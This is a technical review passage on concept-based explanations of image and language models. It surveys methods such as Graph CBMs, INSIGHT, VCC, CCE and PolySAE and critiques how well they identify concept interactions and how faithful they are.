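Expert rules avoid the naming problem because people choose both the concepts and their combinations. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) uses such rules to explain images of bees and other subjects. According to one rule, a green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs. The paper's method, FLUENT, picks the rule that best fits an image and illustrates that rule. It highlights the relevant part of the image for a concept that should be present, and shows a different image containing the concept for one that should be absent.

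To choose a rule, FLUENT combines the network's predicted class with the outputs of separate concept predictors, which Mirhaji and colleagues train on labelled examples. It accounts for how often each predictor is wrong and how common each concept is. To score a rule, it multiplies these probabilities for each combination of concepts that satisfies the rule, then adds the products. The final confidence in a rule is its score divided by the sum of all the rules' scores.

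The score uses only the concepts that a rule mentions, so it can favour short rules. Suppose every concept is present in half of the images and every predictor is right 90% of the time. Before FLUENT accounts for the predicted class, a rule that requires five concepts, all detected, gets 0.45⁵ ≈ 0.018, while a rule that requires two concepts, only one of which was detected, gets 0.45 × 0.05 ≈ 0.023. The predicted class may correct this, but the confidence is not the probability that a rule is true. Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge that rules of different lengths draw on different evidence.

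FLUENT also does not search for interactions in the network. Mirhaji and colleagues say that the chosen rule is not a reconstruction of the classifier's internal decision process. A network could recognise sweat bees by their background, and FLUENT might still present the rule about green heads and pollen because its separate predictors found those features in the image. Even if the network used the rule's four concepts, it might only add up their effects, with no interaction between them.

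## Learning relations between concepts during training

FLUENT can only choose among rules that experts have written. Several other methods derive links between concepts from data, without annotations of which concepts are related. Most learn the links while training a classifier or a sparse autoencoder, and one extracts them from a trained network. The papers call these links relations, compositions or interactions. Depending on the method, a link can mean that two concepts occur together, that one helps to activate the other, or that their vectors add up to a third.

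### A graph that passes on concept scores

*Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) inserts a graph between the concept scores and the label head. (This is not the Xu who led the work on Energy-Based CBMs.) A Graph CBM starts from ordinary concept scores. Without concept labels, it computes each score by comparing CLIP's vector for the image with CLIP's vector for the concept's name. With concept labels, a small network learns to predict the scores from the image's vector. The pretrained encoders stay frozen in both cases.

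The graph is a table A with one row and one column per concept, where each entry is the weight of the edge between two concepts. The entries start as random numbers, and training adjusts them like any other weights. All images share the same table.

The model then updates the scores by passing messages along the edges. Write c for the list of scores, Ã for the table A with 1 added to each diagonal entry, and D for a diagonal table of the row sums of Ã. One round of messages computes

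new scores = σ(D^(−1/2) Ã D^(−1/2) c),

where σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The added 1 lets a concept keep part of its own score, and D stops concepts with many neighbours from getting very high scores. The model runs three rounds, each with its own table, and the label head receives the final scores.

Suppose two concepts, "fur" and "whiskers", have scores of 0.9 and 0.3 and are joined by an edge of weight 0.5. Each row of Ã adds up to 1.5, so after one round of message passing the score for "fur" is (0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) / 1.5 = 0.7 and the score for "whiskers" is (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 1.5 = 0.5. The gap between the scores has narrowed from 0.6 to 0.2.

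### What the training rewards

Without concept labels, a Graph CBM minimises

class loss + α(L_emb + L_act) + β × (sum of the absolute edge weights).

The last term removes weak edges. L_emb and L_act are contrastive losses, which train the model to match each image with its own concepts rather than those of other images. For L_emb, the model also passes the concepts' text vectors along the edges, weighted by their scores, and averages the results. This average should be closer to the vector of its own image than to the vectors of others. L_act compares the updated scores with the image's vector in the same way, after a small network has converted that vector into a list as long as the list of scores.

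With these two losses, an edge survives if it helps the model classify images or tell them apart, even if the linked concepts are unrelated in the world. L_act also rewards scores for carrying any information that identifies the image, whatever the concepts' names mean. Xu and colleagues intend this. A linear classifier on the image features reaches 81.19% on CUB, and they want the scores to keep more of the information that the bottleneck discards. But Minimal CBMs are designed to remove this kind of information, so L_act may well increase leakage.

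When training uses concept labels, a concept loss replaces L_emb. The formula still includes the penalty on edge weights, but β is listed as 0 for these experiments, so the penalty has no effect. The lack of a penalty probably helps explain why these graphs were denser than those trained without concept labels.

### Results with and without concept labels

The first table shows class accuracy without concept labels, averaged over ten training runs. The post-hoc CBM trains only a linear classifier on concept scores from an existing model. HAM10000 is a set of photographs of skin lesions.

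| Dataset | Label-free CBM | With graph | Post-hoc CBM | With graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 73.90% | 75.59% | 74.69% | 77.95% |
| Flower102 | 84.77% | 86.00% | 79.01% | 89.25% |
| HAM10000 | 66.76% | 67.47% | 77.61% | 78.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.40% | 86.54% | 95.71% | 95.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.16% | 65.96% | 80.02% | 80.86% |

The graph helped in every case, but the gains were mostly small apart from the ten points on flowers. On ImageNet, it raised the post-hoc CBM's accuracy from 77.49% to 78.48%.

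The next table shows the results with concept labels. The concept columns give the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that an image with a concept gets a higher score for it than an image without it. Guessing would give 50%.

| Dataset | Class accuracy, CBM | Class accuracy, Graph CBM | Concept AUC, CBM | Concept AUC, Graph CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 78.45% | 80.03% | 70.40% | 68.33% |
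| AwA2 | 95.24% | 95.34% | 97.48% | 97.05% |
| Chest X-rays | 66.40% | 66.82% | 83.41% | 83.20% |

Xu and colleagues say that the graph matches or surpasses the baseline on concept prediction. This is true when they add it to a concept embedding model, where both kinds of prediction improved slightly on all three datasets. In the ordinary CBM, concept prediction got worse on all three, although the difference for X-rays is well within the variation between runs. Better classes from worse concepts are what one would expect from leakage, but they do not prove it. (An appendix gives the concept AUC of the Graph CBM on CUB as 83.20%, which is the main table's figure for X-rays.)

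Xu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to message passing. An experiment on CUB supports this, since the contrastive losses helped mostly when the model had a graph. On CIFAR-100, however, adding the graph to the post-hoc CBM without these losses lowered accuracy from 80.02% to 75.67%. They also argue that the graph adds too few parameters for extra capacity to be the main cause. But with the 370 concepts they list for CUB, three tables contain 410,700 weights, compared with 74,000 in a linear head for 200 species. Replacing the graph with an ordinary hidden layer of the same size would test this better.

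Xu and colleagues also tested whether the learned graph resembles real relations. They had ChatGPT list 50 pairs of highly correlated bird concepts and used these pairs as the graph. Accuracy on CUB was 77.69%, against 77.14% with the learned graph. They conclude that the learned graph can match a true one. The two graphs are about equally useful, but their similar accuracy can't show which of them describes birds correctly. One of the less obvious links in the learned graph connects "a loud, harsh cry" and "a raucous call", which are nearly synonyms and aren't visible in a photograph.

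Many edges were also unnecessary in the model trained with concept labels. Xu and colleagues removed edges one at a time, restoring an edge only if its removal lowered accuracy. This reduced the graph for CUB from 679 edges to 239 and raised class accuracy from 80.03% to 80.40%. Someone who read the original graph as a list of relations would therefore have included 440 that the classifier did not need.

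### How corrections travel along the edges

A user of a Graph CBM corrects the scores before the messages are passed, so a correction also affects neighbouring concepts. In the example, changing "whiskers" from 0.3 to 1 raises its updated score from 0.5 to 0.97 and that of "fur" from 0.7 to 0.93. The updated score for "whiskers" stays below 1 because the score for "fur" lowers it. If "fur" had a score of 0, the updated score for "whiskers" would be only 0.67, even though the user marked the whiskers as present. Stochastic CBMs avoid this by passing a 1 for the corrected concept to the label head.

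Correcting concepts improved Graph CBMs more than ordinary CBMs on CUB and the chest X-rays, where concept labels were available. The Energy-Based CBM did poorly after a few corrections but about as well as the Graph CBM when all concepts were corrected. It also has to search for the best combination of concepts after each correction, whereas a Graph CBM only repeats its message passing.

The experiments without concept labels are much weaker evidence, because they had no true concept values to insert. For each class, Xu and colleagues computed the average concept scores of the correctly classified images and of the misclassified ones. They then added the difference to the scores of misclassified images from that class. Choosing the difference requires knowing the true class, which is what the model is supposed to predict. These experiments show that a graph helps the model respond when its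 concept scores are shifted towards the right class, but they don't show that it helps a person who notices a mistaken concept.

Xu and colleagues also masked or altered some of the scores and found accuracy fell less when the affected concepts had neighbours in the graph. They suggest the neighbours restore the missing information. Another possibility is that linked concepts are often near-duplicates, like the two bird calls, so losing one does little harm in any model.

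### Whether an edge is an interaction

An edge changes how much two concepts count, but it need not make the effect of one depend on the other. Suppose a linear label head gives "fur" a weight of 2 and "whiskers" a weight of 1. With the edge of 0.5, the logit in terms of the original scores is

2 × (fur + 0.5 × whiskers) / 1.5 + (whiskers + 0.5 × fur) / 1.5 = 1.67 × fur + 1.33 × whiskers.

This is another weighted sum, so I is zero. As long as all scores and edges are positive, ReLU has no effect, and the messages and the label head combine into a single linear layer. The edge only moves some weight from "fur" to "whiskers".

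A negative edge can produce an interaction. With a weight of −0.5, each row of Ã adds up to 0.5, and the updated score for "fur" is max(0, 2 × fur − whiskers). This is 2 if only fur is present, 1 if both are, and 0 otherwise, so I = 1 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −1. Whether an edge creates an interaction therefore depends on its sign, on the other scores and on σ.

A missing edge between two concepts does not rule out an interaction, because the label head, which Xu and colleagues describe as an MLP, can combine any two concepts regardless of the graph. To measure an interaction, an analyst would have to set the two concepts' original scores to four combinations of values, run the message passing and the label head for each, and compare the four logits.

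The edges may also reflect how the classes were defined. Xu and colleagues report that edges tend to connect concepts in the same class. For the chest X-rays, they created the three classes themselves by sorting 11 findings into groups, such as diseases of the lung tissue. "Pneumonia" and "lung lesion" are in the same class, so an edge between them may not reflect how the two findings occur in patients.

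### Parents and children from shared patches

*INSIGHT* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) derives edges between concepts from how often they occur together, without class labels. It divides each image into 196 patches, computes CLIP features for each patch, and averages them over similar patches to reduce noise. A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder then learns 8,192 concepts from about two billion patches, with an average of 12 active in each patch. The first small group of concepts has to reconstruct the features by itself, as does each larger group that contains it. This encourages the first group to capture general concepts and the concepts added in larger groups to capture details.

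For two concepts j and k, Wittenmayer and colleagues compute

D(j, k) = (activation of j in patches where k is also active) / (activation of j in all patches),

where both activations are sums over the whole dataset. If D(j, k) is at least 0.75, k becomes a parent of j.

For example, suppose "sailboat" is active in three patches, with strengths of 4, 3 and 1, and "ship" is active in the first two. Then D is 7/8, or about 0.88, so "ship" is a parent of "sailboat". Now suppose "ship" is active in ten patches, with a strength of 2 in each. Only two of these contain "sailboat", so D in the other direction is 4/20, or 0.2, and "sailboat" is not a parent of "ship".

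Comparing patches instead of whole images avoids some misleading links. Cows often stand in fields, so "cow" and "field" occur in many of the same images, but usually in different patches. The edges still mix two kinds of hierarchy. Both "leatherback turtle" and "turtle shell" can be children of "turtle", although the first is a kind of turtle and the second is part of one. D also does not account for how common the parent is. A concept active in 80% of all patches would be a parent of any concept independent of it.

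Wittenmayer and colleagues tested the edges by showing online workers the most strongly activating images for 990 pairs of linked concepts and 110 random pairs. Workers rated how related the two concepts were on a scale from 1 to 5. More than half of the ratings for linked pairs were 4 or 5, and more than 80% were at least 3. However, the researchers excluded anyone who had rated a random pair above 3. This removes careless workers, but it also means that no remaining rating of a random pair could be above 3, so the random pairs are no longer a fair comparison.

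The graph also helps with naming concepts. A concept from a later group may encode only what distinguishes a sailboat from other ships, so its vector alone can be far from CLIP's vector for "sailboat". Adding the parents' vectors before comparing gives better matches. Some names still seem to result from spurious correlations, which Wittenmayer and colleagues attribute to CLIP.

With a linear classifier on top, Insight reached 78.9% on ImageNet, close to the 79.5% of *Discover-then-Name*. The classifier adds up the contributions of "ship" and "sailboat" like any others. An explanation can group the two concepts under a common parent, but this does not make the effect of one depend on the other. The graph's edges describe dependence between the autoencoder's concepts, and the graph would be the same whatever classes the developer later chose.

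### Links between layers

A different kind of edge shows which earlier concepts help a network form a later one. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, by Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, extracts such edges from a trained classifier without changing it. The method takes a set of images from one class, such as tow trucks, and a choice of layers. It needs no concept labels.

The method starts at the last chosen layer and divides each image into regions with similar activations. It then subdivides these regions at the layer below, and so on. Early layers respond to small parts of an image, so the regions get smaller closer to the input. The method cuts out each region, enlarges it, runs it through the network on its own, and clusters the resulting activations. The centre of each cluster is a concept.

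The weight of an edge generalises the TCAV score. The method computes a concept activation vector for the earlier concept, using that concept's regions as examples. It then moves the earlier-layer activations of all the later concept's regions slightly along this vector. The edge weight is the share of these regions whose later-layer activations move closer to the centre of the later concept. For the final edges, the class logit replaces the later concept.

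In a network called VGG16, for example, a "wheels" concept and an "asphalt" concept in the eighth layer both have edges to a "wheel on the road" concept in the ninth. These edges do not show whether the two earlier concepts interact, with the later concept appearing only when both are present. Suppose one network computes the later concept as a + b, where a and b are the earlier concepts, and another computes it as ab. The interaction is 0 in the first network and 1 in the second. But the method only examines regions that contain the later concept, and if both a and b are present there, a small increase in either raises both the sum and the product, so all the edge weights would be 1 in both networks.

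Kowal and colleagues tested whether the concepts affect the network's predictions by suppressing one random concept in each of four layers, for 50 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions. When the network's input was limited to a concept's image regions, concepts with stronger paths to the class tended to produce higher logits for it.

In the connectomes of three image classifiers examined at every layer, the number of concepts per class peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through the network and fell to about two at the end. Those two were typically the object and its background, so the background often contributed to the answer. In the final layer, edge weights varied more in transformers than in convolutional networks, which suggests that transformers distinguish more between important and unimportant concepts. In a comparison of one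 convolutional network and one transformer on a single class, tow trucks, more than half of the concepts in the convolutional network's last layers showed background, while the transformer had only one such concept.

Kowal and colleagues also used connectomes to examine a photograph of a tricycle that a network misclassified as a rickshaw. They compared regions of the photograph with the concepts of both classes. The wheel and handlebars were closest to tricycle concepts, but the background and folding hood were closest to rickshaw concepts. They concluded that the network focused too much on the hood. This is plausible, but closeness to a concept does not measure that concept's effect on the classification. Running the network again with the hood covered would test the explanation directly, and covering the background as well would show whether the two interact.

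### Concepts whose vectors add up

Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, look for concepts that combine in a predictable way. Existing methods may find one vector for white birds and another for small birds, but the sum of the two does not necessarily point to small white birds. Write R(c) for the vector of a concept c. Two concepts are compositional in their sense if, for some positive weights w₁ and w₂,

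R(c₁ and c₂) = w₁R(c₁) + w₂R(c₂).

This definition excludes interactions. An image's score for a concept measures how closely the image's vector aligns with the concept's vector, so the score for a combination is also a weighted sum of the scores for its parts. With both weights at 1, a medium-sized, greyish bird that scores 0.5 for "small" and 0.5 for "white" gets 1.0 for "small white bird". So does a large white bird that scores 0.1 and 0.9. A score that required both properties would be higher for the first bird. The more concepts interact, the more their combination differs from the sum of its parts, and the less compositional it is in this sense.

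To find out which vectors combine well, Stein and colleagues averaged CLIP's vectors for images with known properties, such as red objects or spheres. The averaged vectors were roughly perpendicular when they represented different attributes, such as a colour and a shape, but not when they represented two values of the same attribute, such as red and blue.

Their method, Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE), enforces this pattern. It searches for a small subspace in which the images' vectors form distinct clusters, alternating between adjusting the subspace and recomputing the clusters. The cluster centres become the concepts of one attribute, such as colour. CCE then removes this subspace from all the vectors and searches for the next attribute, so the new concepts are perpendicular to those already found. CCE uses no labels, but the user has to choose the number of attributes, the number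 of concepts in each, and the size of the subspaces.

Stein and colleagues tested CCE on computer-generated objects of three shapes and three colours, and on a subset of CUB with birds of three colours and three sizes. In one test, a linear model predicted each combination from the scores for its two parts. The table shows mean average precision, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Concepts | Generated objects | Birds |
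|---|---|---|
| Averages of labelled images | 1.000 | 0.808 |
| CCE | 1.000 | 0.648 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.981 | 0.663 |
| Clustering | 0.834 | 0.651 |

CCE recovered the generated colours and shapes almost perfectly, but on birds it did slightly worse than three older methods, including the two in the table. It did better on a second measure, how closely the vectors of an image's concepts add up to the vector of the image, with an error on birds of 0.459 against 0.472 for principal component analysis. Its concepts were also the closest to the averages of labelled images. These results support the claim that CCE finds more accurate vectors, but for birds, whether those vectors combine better depends on the measure.

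On the full CUB dataset, CCE found concepts that nobody had annotated, such as birds held in a person's hand. Adding the vector for this concept to the one for white birds gave a vector whose top images showed white birds in hands. The researchers named the concepts by looking at images, which they acknowledge takes considerable effort when there are many concepts.

They also note that some concepts do not combine this way, such as "hot dog", whose meaning is not the sum of "hot" and "dog". CCE leaves out such cases, although in these the combination adds something that the individual concepts lack.

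### Products of features

PolySAE, a sparse autoencoder by Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, is designed for combinations of this kind. An ordinary sparse autoencoder reconstructs a network's activations by adding up one fixed vector per active feature. If "star" and "coffee" are both active, the reconstruction is the same whether the text concerns Starbucks or an actor drinking coffee, unless a separate feature for Starbucks exists. PolySAE keeps the ordinary encoder but adds products of features to the decoder:

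reconstruction = constant + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z).

Here z is the list of feature strengths. Az is the usual weighted sum, z ⊗ z contains the products of all pairs, and z ⊗ z ⊗ z contains the products of all triples. The tables A, B and Γ turn z and these products into activations. Training sets the factors λ₂ and λ₃.

With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, too many to give each its own vector. In the version for GPT-2 Small, PolySAE instead gives each feature a list of 64 numbers. For each pair, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and uses a shared table to turn the 64 products into a direction in activation space. The additional terms increase the number of parameters by only about 3%.

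Suppose for simplicity that each feature's list holds one number, 0.6 for "star" and 0.5 for "coffee". PolySAE adds the numbers of the active features and squares the result. This gives 0.36 for "star" alone, 0.25 for "coffee" alone, 1.1² = 1.21 for both, and 0 for neither, so I = 1.21 − 0.36 − 0.25 + 0 = 0.6. This is an interaction in the strict sense, but PolySAE's output is a reconstructed activation, so an analyst would still have to follow that activation through the remaining layers to find out whether the two features interact in the network's answer.

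Koromilas and colleagues tested PolySAE on four language models, GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Gemma-2-2B. Its reconstruction errors were similar to those of ordinary sparse autoencoders, but its individual features predicted properties of texts, such as their language or topic, more accurately. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by about 8% on average.

They also tested whether the products merely reflect which features occur together. For GPT-2 Small, they measured the strength of each pair's interaction from the decoder's weights and counted how often both features were active in a million texts. The correlation between the two was only 0.06. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the covariance between features had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence.

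The low correlation is good evidence that PolySAE's interactions do not just reflect co-occurrence. It does not show that they are meaningful, because random weights would also have a correlation near zero. The correlation of 0.82 for covariance is a weak baseline, since covariance measures how features vary together.

Ratings by a language model, GPT-4o-mini, are better evidence of meaning. It rated 70,000 pairs of features by how well the contexts matched the two features' combined meaning, and about 12% scored above 0.9. But a language model can find a connection between many pairs of words, so the 12% means little without the rate for random pairs. Koromilas and colleagues also picked out examples by hand, such as "coffee" and "star" in a text about Starbucks.

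In another experiment, Koromilas and colleagues added the sum of two features' ordinary vectors to GPT-2's activations to steer it towards the features' combination, such as the Keystone pipeline for "Canada" and "oil". In 230 of 324 cases, the intended word ranked higher than without steering. Because the steering vector was a sum, the experiment tests the additive part of the decoder but not the products, although Koromilas and colleagues present the result as evidence that the interactions affect the model's behaviour.

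Nothing in the decoder is specific to text, so a researcher could train it on the image patches that Insight uses. The product of the features for "black" and "wing" might then represent a black wing. The results for language models are not evidence that this would work, because image features may combine differently.

### The methods compared

| Method | Input | What an edge or term means | Labels in use | What the structure concerns |
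|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph CBM | Images and a list of concepts | Part of one concept's score passes to another | Class labels, and optionally concept labels | Dependence, mixed with effect on the class |
| Insight | Patches of images | The child is mostly active where the parent is | None for the graph | Dependence |
| Visual Concept Connectome | A trained classifier and images of one class | More of the earlier concept brings the later one closer | Class labels | Effect on later concepts and the class |
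| CCE | Vectors of images | Two concepts' vectors add up to that of their combination | None | Composition without interaction |
| PolySAE | Activations of a language model | A product of features changes the reconstruction | None | Composition with interaction |

"None" refers to labels that the method itself uses. Insight and the image experiments with CCE also depend on CLIP, which learned from captions.

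An analyst could use the links in any of these structures to choose which pairs to test for interactions, but they are a poor guide to where interactions are. Testing only linked pairs would save a great deal of computation, since Insight's 8,192 concepts form 33.5 million pairs. However, if a class depends on the exclusive-or of two independent concepts, those concepts rarely occur together often enough to be linked. Linked pairs are also harder to test because the child concept is seldom active without its parent, as with a beak and a head.

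## How to tell whether a discovered interaction is real

A search can report an interaction that the network does not contain. The interaction may exist on only one output scale, or come from a baseline that mixes up correlated concepts. It may reflect a concept missing from the list, a concept vector that represents two things at once, or the particular set of concepts the method extracted. A search that tests thousands of pairs will also find some interactions by chance.

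### One concept that looks like two

Suppose a network recognises a species only by its white eye ring, which adds 4 to the logit. The concept list includes "black cap" and "yellow breast" but not the eye ring, and in the data the eye ring appears exactly when the other two do. An analyst who fits a label head with a product term to the network's logits gets

logit = 4 × (black cap) × (yellow breast).

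The fit is perfect and I is 4, but the network computes no such product. More photographs of the same kind cannot expose the mistake, because the head and the network give the same logit for every bird in the data. Edited photographs can:

| Edited image | Fitted head | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Cap, breast and eye ring | 4 | 4 |
| Cap and breast, no eye ring | 4 | 0 |
| Breast and eye ring, no cap | 0 | 4 |
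| Eye ring only | 0 | 4 |

Only the second row requires someone to suspect the eye ring. An analyst who doesn't know that the ring matters leaves it in place while painting out the cap and the breast, separately and together. The logit is then 4 in all four cases, so I is 0.

The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. If 90% of birds with both features have the eye ring, and 10% of all other birds do, the average logit is 3.6 for birds with both features and 0.4 for the rest, so the fitted interaction is still 3.2. The product correctly describes the data, where the cap and breast together predict the ring, but it doesn't correctly describe the network.

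Correlation can cause errors even when the list is complete. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) warns that a method can fit a curved effect of one variable as an interaction between that variable and another that is closely correlated with it. If a logit equals a², and b is nearly always equal to a, the product ab fits almost as well. This can happen only with soft scores, since a² equals a when a is 0 or 1. The paper recommends discouraging such interactions during fitting by rewarding rules that use the same variable repeatedly.

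An analysis can also attribute a real interaction to the wrong feature. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) simulates this with the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2x₁x₂. Only x₂ changes the effect of x₁, but x₃ can appear to do so because it is correlated with x₂. To prevent this, the paper adds a screening step that selects the interacting features before the main analysis. *SAILS* (2026) avoided a similar mistake in simulations with known interactions, correctly classifying a noise feature as non-interacting even though it was strongly correlated with the feature under study. However, a method that uses only the listed features cannot rule out that the interaction involves an unlisted one.

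### Vectors that move two concepts

Inside a network, an analyst usually switches a concept on by moving the activations along its vector. This gives the correct I only if moving along each vector changes only that vector's concept. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call one concept's vector entangled with a second concept if activations from images with the second concept always lie further along the vector than activations from images without it.

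They tested for entanglement with Elements, a generator of synthetic images that contain several shapes, each with its own colour, texture and position. They trained networks on three versions of the data and measured the cosine similarity between concept vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. When all combinations of colour and shape were equally common, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. When red and triangle always occurred together, the vectors were almost as similar as repeated estimates of the same vector. Concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarity, so the "red" vector also encoded "not blue" and "not green".

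Entanglement changed the explanations. For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores in the first version of the data, but "red" also did in the second. Nicolson and colleagues consider the high score for "red" misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle. This is not quite conclusive, because every red striped shape in the second version is a triangle, so a network could use red as extra evidence without making a mistake. Testing the network on images of red striped squares would settle the question.

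An entangled vector can also create a false interaction. Suppose an output depends only on the amount of red, r, and only above a threshold, as max(0, r − 1). Moving along the "red" vector adds 1 to r, and moving along the "triangle" vector, which is entangled with red, adds 0.5. Starting from r = 0, the output is 0 after either move alone and 0.5 after both, so the interaction I is 0.5 even though the output doesn't depend on triangles. If the output were linear in the activations, the same vector would give triangles a false effect but no false interaction.

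The choice of layer can also change the result. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next. Nicolson and colleagues scored the agreement between layers from 0 to 1 and found that 23% of the scores for Elements and 14% for a network trained on ImageNet were 0.5 or lower. They recommend computing vectors in several layers and checking that the similarities between concepts make sense.

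A skin cancer example from Nicolson and colleagues shows why a plausible result is not enough. They trained a network to detect melanoma and built vectors for signs that doctors use. Vectors built with random images for contrast identified these signs with only 50% to 65% accuracy. Using images that lacked the sign instead raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%, but the vector for "regular vascular structures" was then most similar to the vector for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures". Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores for the medical concepts, even though the scores looked sensible, with irregular signs counting towards malignancy in most layers.

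### Different dictionaries, different interactions

A further problem with concept discovery is non-identifiability, which means that the data do not determine which concepts a method should find. Each method extracts a list of directions, called a dictionary. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) point out in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well, and that small changes in the training of a sparse autoencoder can produce very different ones.

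Their paper compares concepts, not interactions, but an invented example shows that the problem carries over. Suppose a layer has two activations, x and y, and the network's output is xy. One dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its concept scores are simply x and y. Another has the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), with scores s and t, so x = s + t and y = s − t. Both reconstruct every activation exactly, and as long as x ≥ y ≥ 0, no score is negative. In the second dictionary the output is

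xy = (s + t)(s − t) = s² − t²,

which has a separate term for each concept and no product. For an image with x = 3 and y = 1, and therefore s = 2 and t = 1, raising the scores by 1 gives these outputs:

| Dictionary | Neither raised | First raised | Second raised | Both raised | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| s and t | 3 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Neither analyst has made a mistake, because whether a network contains an interaction depends on the concepts used to describe the network. A claim about an interaction therefore has to specify the full set of concepts used.

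Rocchi and colleagues judge dictionaries by using the concepts of a CBM as a partial reference. The vectors that a dictionary can build by adding its directions in non-negative amounts form a cone, and "coverage" measures how well this cone contains the CBM's concept directions. R² measures how well the autoencoder's scores predict the CBM's scores, and "alignment" measures how closely individual units match individual concepts. All three would be 1 for a perfect match. The table compares trained autoencoders with randomly initialised ones, using activations from the network ResNet-50.

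| Data | Autoencoder | Coverage | R² | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Trained | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| CUB | Random | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet | Trained | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

The random dictionaries had much better coverage, and Rocchi and colleagues attribute this to the dictionaries' wider cones. They therefore advise against relying on any single measure. On CUB, even R² hardly distinguished a trained autoencoder from a random one. The low alignment matters most for interactions, because the trained autoencoder for CUB held nearly all the information in the CBM's scores but spread it over many units. An interaction between two of those units is therefore not an interaction between two concepts that a person would name.

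### When the data do determine the concepts

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) prove in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* that, under certain conditions, comparing classes is enough to recover the concepts that generated the images. Their theorem guarantees that each recovered concept corresponds to exactly one true concept whose prevalence differs between classes. The order of the concepts remains unknown, and each score may be a reversible distortion of the true one, such as its cube.

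This would be enough to decide whether two concepts interact. If an output is a sum of one term for the crest and one for the wing, it keeps that form when each score is distorted separately. Such distortion can change the size of an interaction, and its sign if it reverses a score, but it cannot create one. Mixing the scores can create an interaction, as the two dictionaries above show, but the theorem rules out mixing.

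The most distinctive condition is structural diversity, which requires that for every concept there is a group of classes in which only one class has it, and every other concept occurs in at least one of the remaining classes. For example, if the concepts are "crest", "red wing" and "hooked beak", comparing a species that has a crest and a hooked beak with one that has a red wing and a hooked beak isolates the crest. As a counterexample, Zheng and colleagues give dog breeds that share features such as "furry" and "barks", which no comparison can separate.

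The theorem also assumes that the images are a smooth, reversible function of the concepts, that the concepts are independent within each class, and that the method favours as few links between classes and concepts as possible. The learned model must also reproduce the distribution of images in each class exactly, which generally requires unlimited data. Independence within classes is doubtful for birds. For example, male cardinals are red nearly all over and females are mostly brown, so a red wing and a red breast occur together even within the species.

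The theorem concerns the concepts underlying the images. A network trained on those images may use only some of these concepts, or mixtures of them, so an analyst still has to test what the network computes, even if every condition of the theorem holds.

### What a faithfulness score can check

A natural test is to rebuild the network's output from the explanation and measure the error. The rule that does the rebuilding is called a surrogate. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that earlier evaluations used surrogates that were too complex, because they reconstructed the activations and ran the rest of the network on them. Someone who reads a list of concepts and importances cannot do that. Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses a weighted sum for each class:

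logit = Σ (importance of concept k) × (score of concept k).

The surrogate's logits and probabilities are compared with the network's for all classes. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If the network gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the error is 0.2.

To test the measures, Kumar and Ahuja built an explanation that should score perfectly, using the weights of the network's last layer. They then randomized its importances, and finally its concepts as well. The table shows the probability error with SURF's surrogate and with the surrogates of two earlier methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP.

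| Explanation | ConceptSHAP | ICE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own weights | 0.865 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 0.865 | 0.000 | 0.862 |
| Random importances and concepts | 0.125 | 0.882 | 0.883 |

ICE's surrogate does not use the importances, so it cannot be used to detect wrong ones. ConceptSHAP's surrogate, which includes a trained network of its own, did best on the completely random explanation.

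Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven concept discovery methods, with five concepts per class, and concluded that none was faithful. On photographs of objects, the error ranged from 0.195 for a sparse autoencoder to 0.932. *CRAFT* had an error of 0.878, although the surrogate's top class matched the network's for 90.6% of the images. Part of this error may arise because *CRAFT* measures importance by Sobol indices, which are shares of variation and aren't meant as weights in a sum. Kumar and Ahuja argue that readers will add up importances anyway, so an explanation should still be faithful when they do.

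SURF cannot confirm an interaction, because its surrogate has no product terms. This is not a problem in the last layer, where each logit is a weighted sum of activations. Kumar and Ahuja say that SURF does not apply to earlier layers. An analyst could add products to the surrogate and check whether this reduces the error on new images, but the false product of black cap and yellow breast would pass this test with zero error.

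Kumar and Ahuja also criticise tests that delete concepts and record how much the output changes. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, or may alter other concepts. The altered input may also be unlike anything in the training data, which would make the network's output unpredictable. Both objections are stronger for interactions, because at least three of the four outputs in I come from altered inputs.

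### A test with a known answer

There is no established standard for verifying a discovered interaction. The procedure below combines the methods and warnings above. It is not a published protocol, and it has no track record as a whole.

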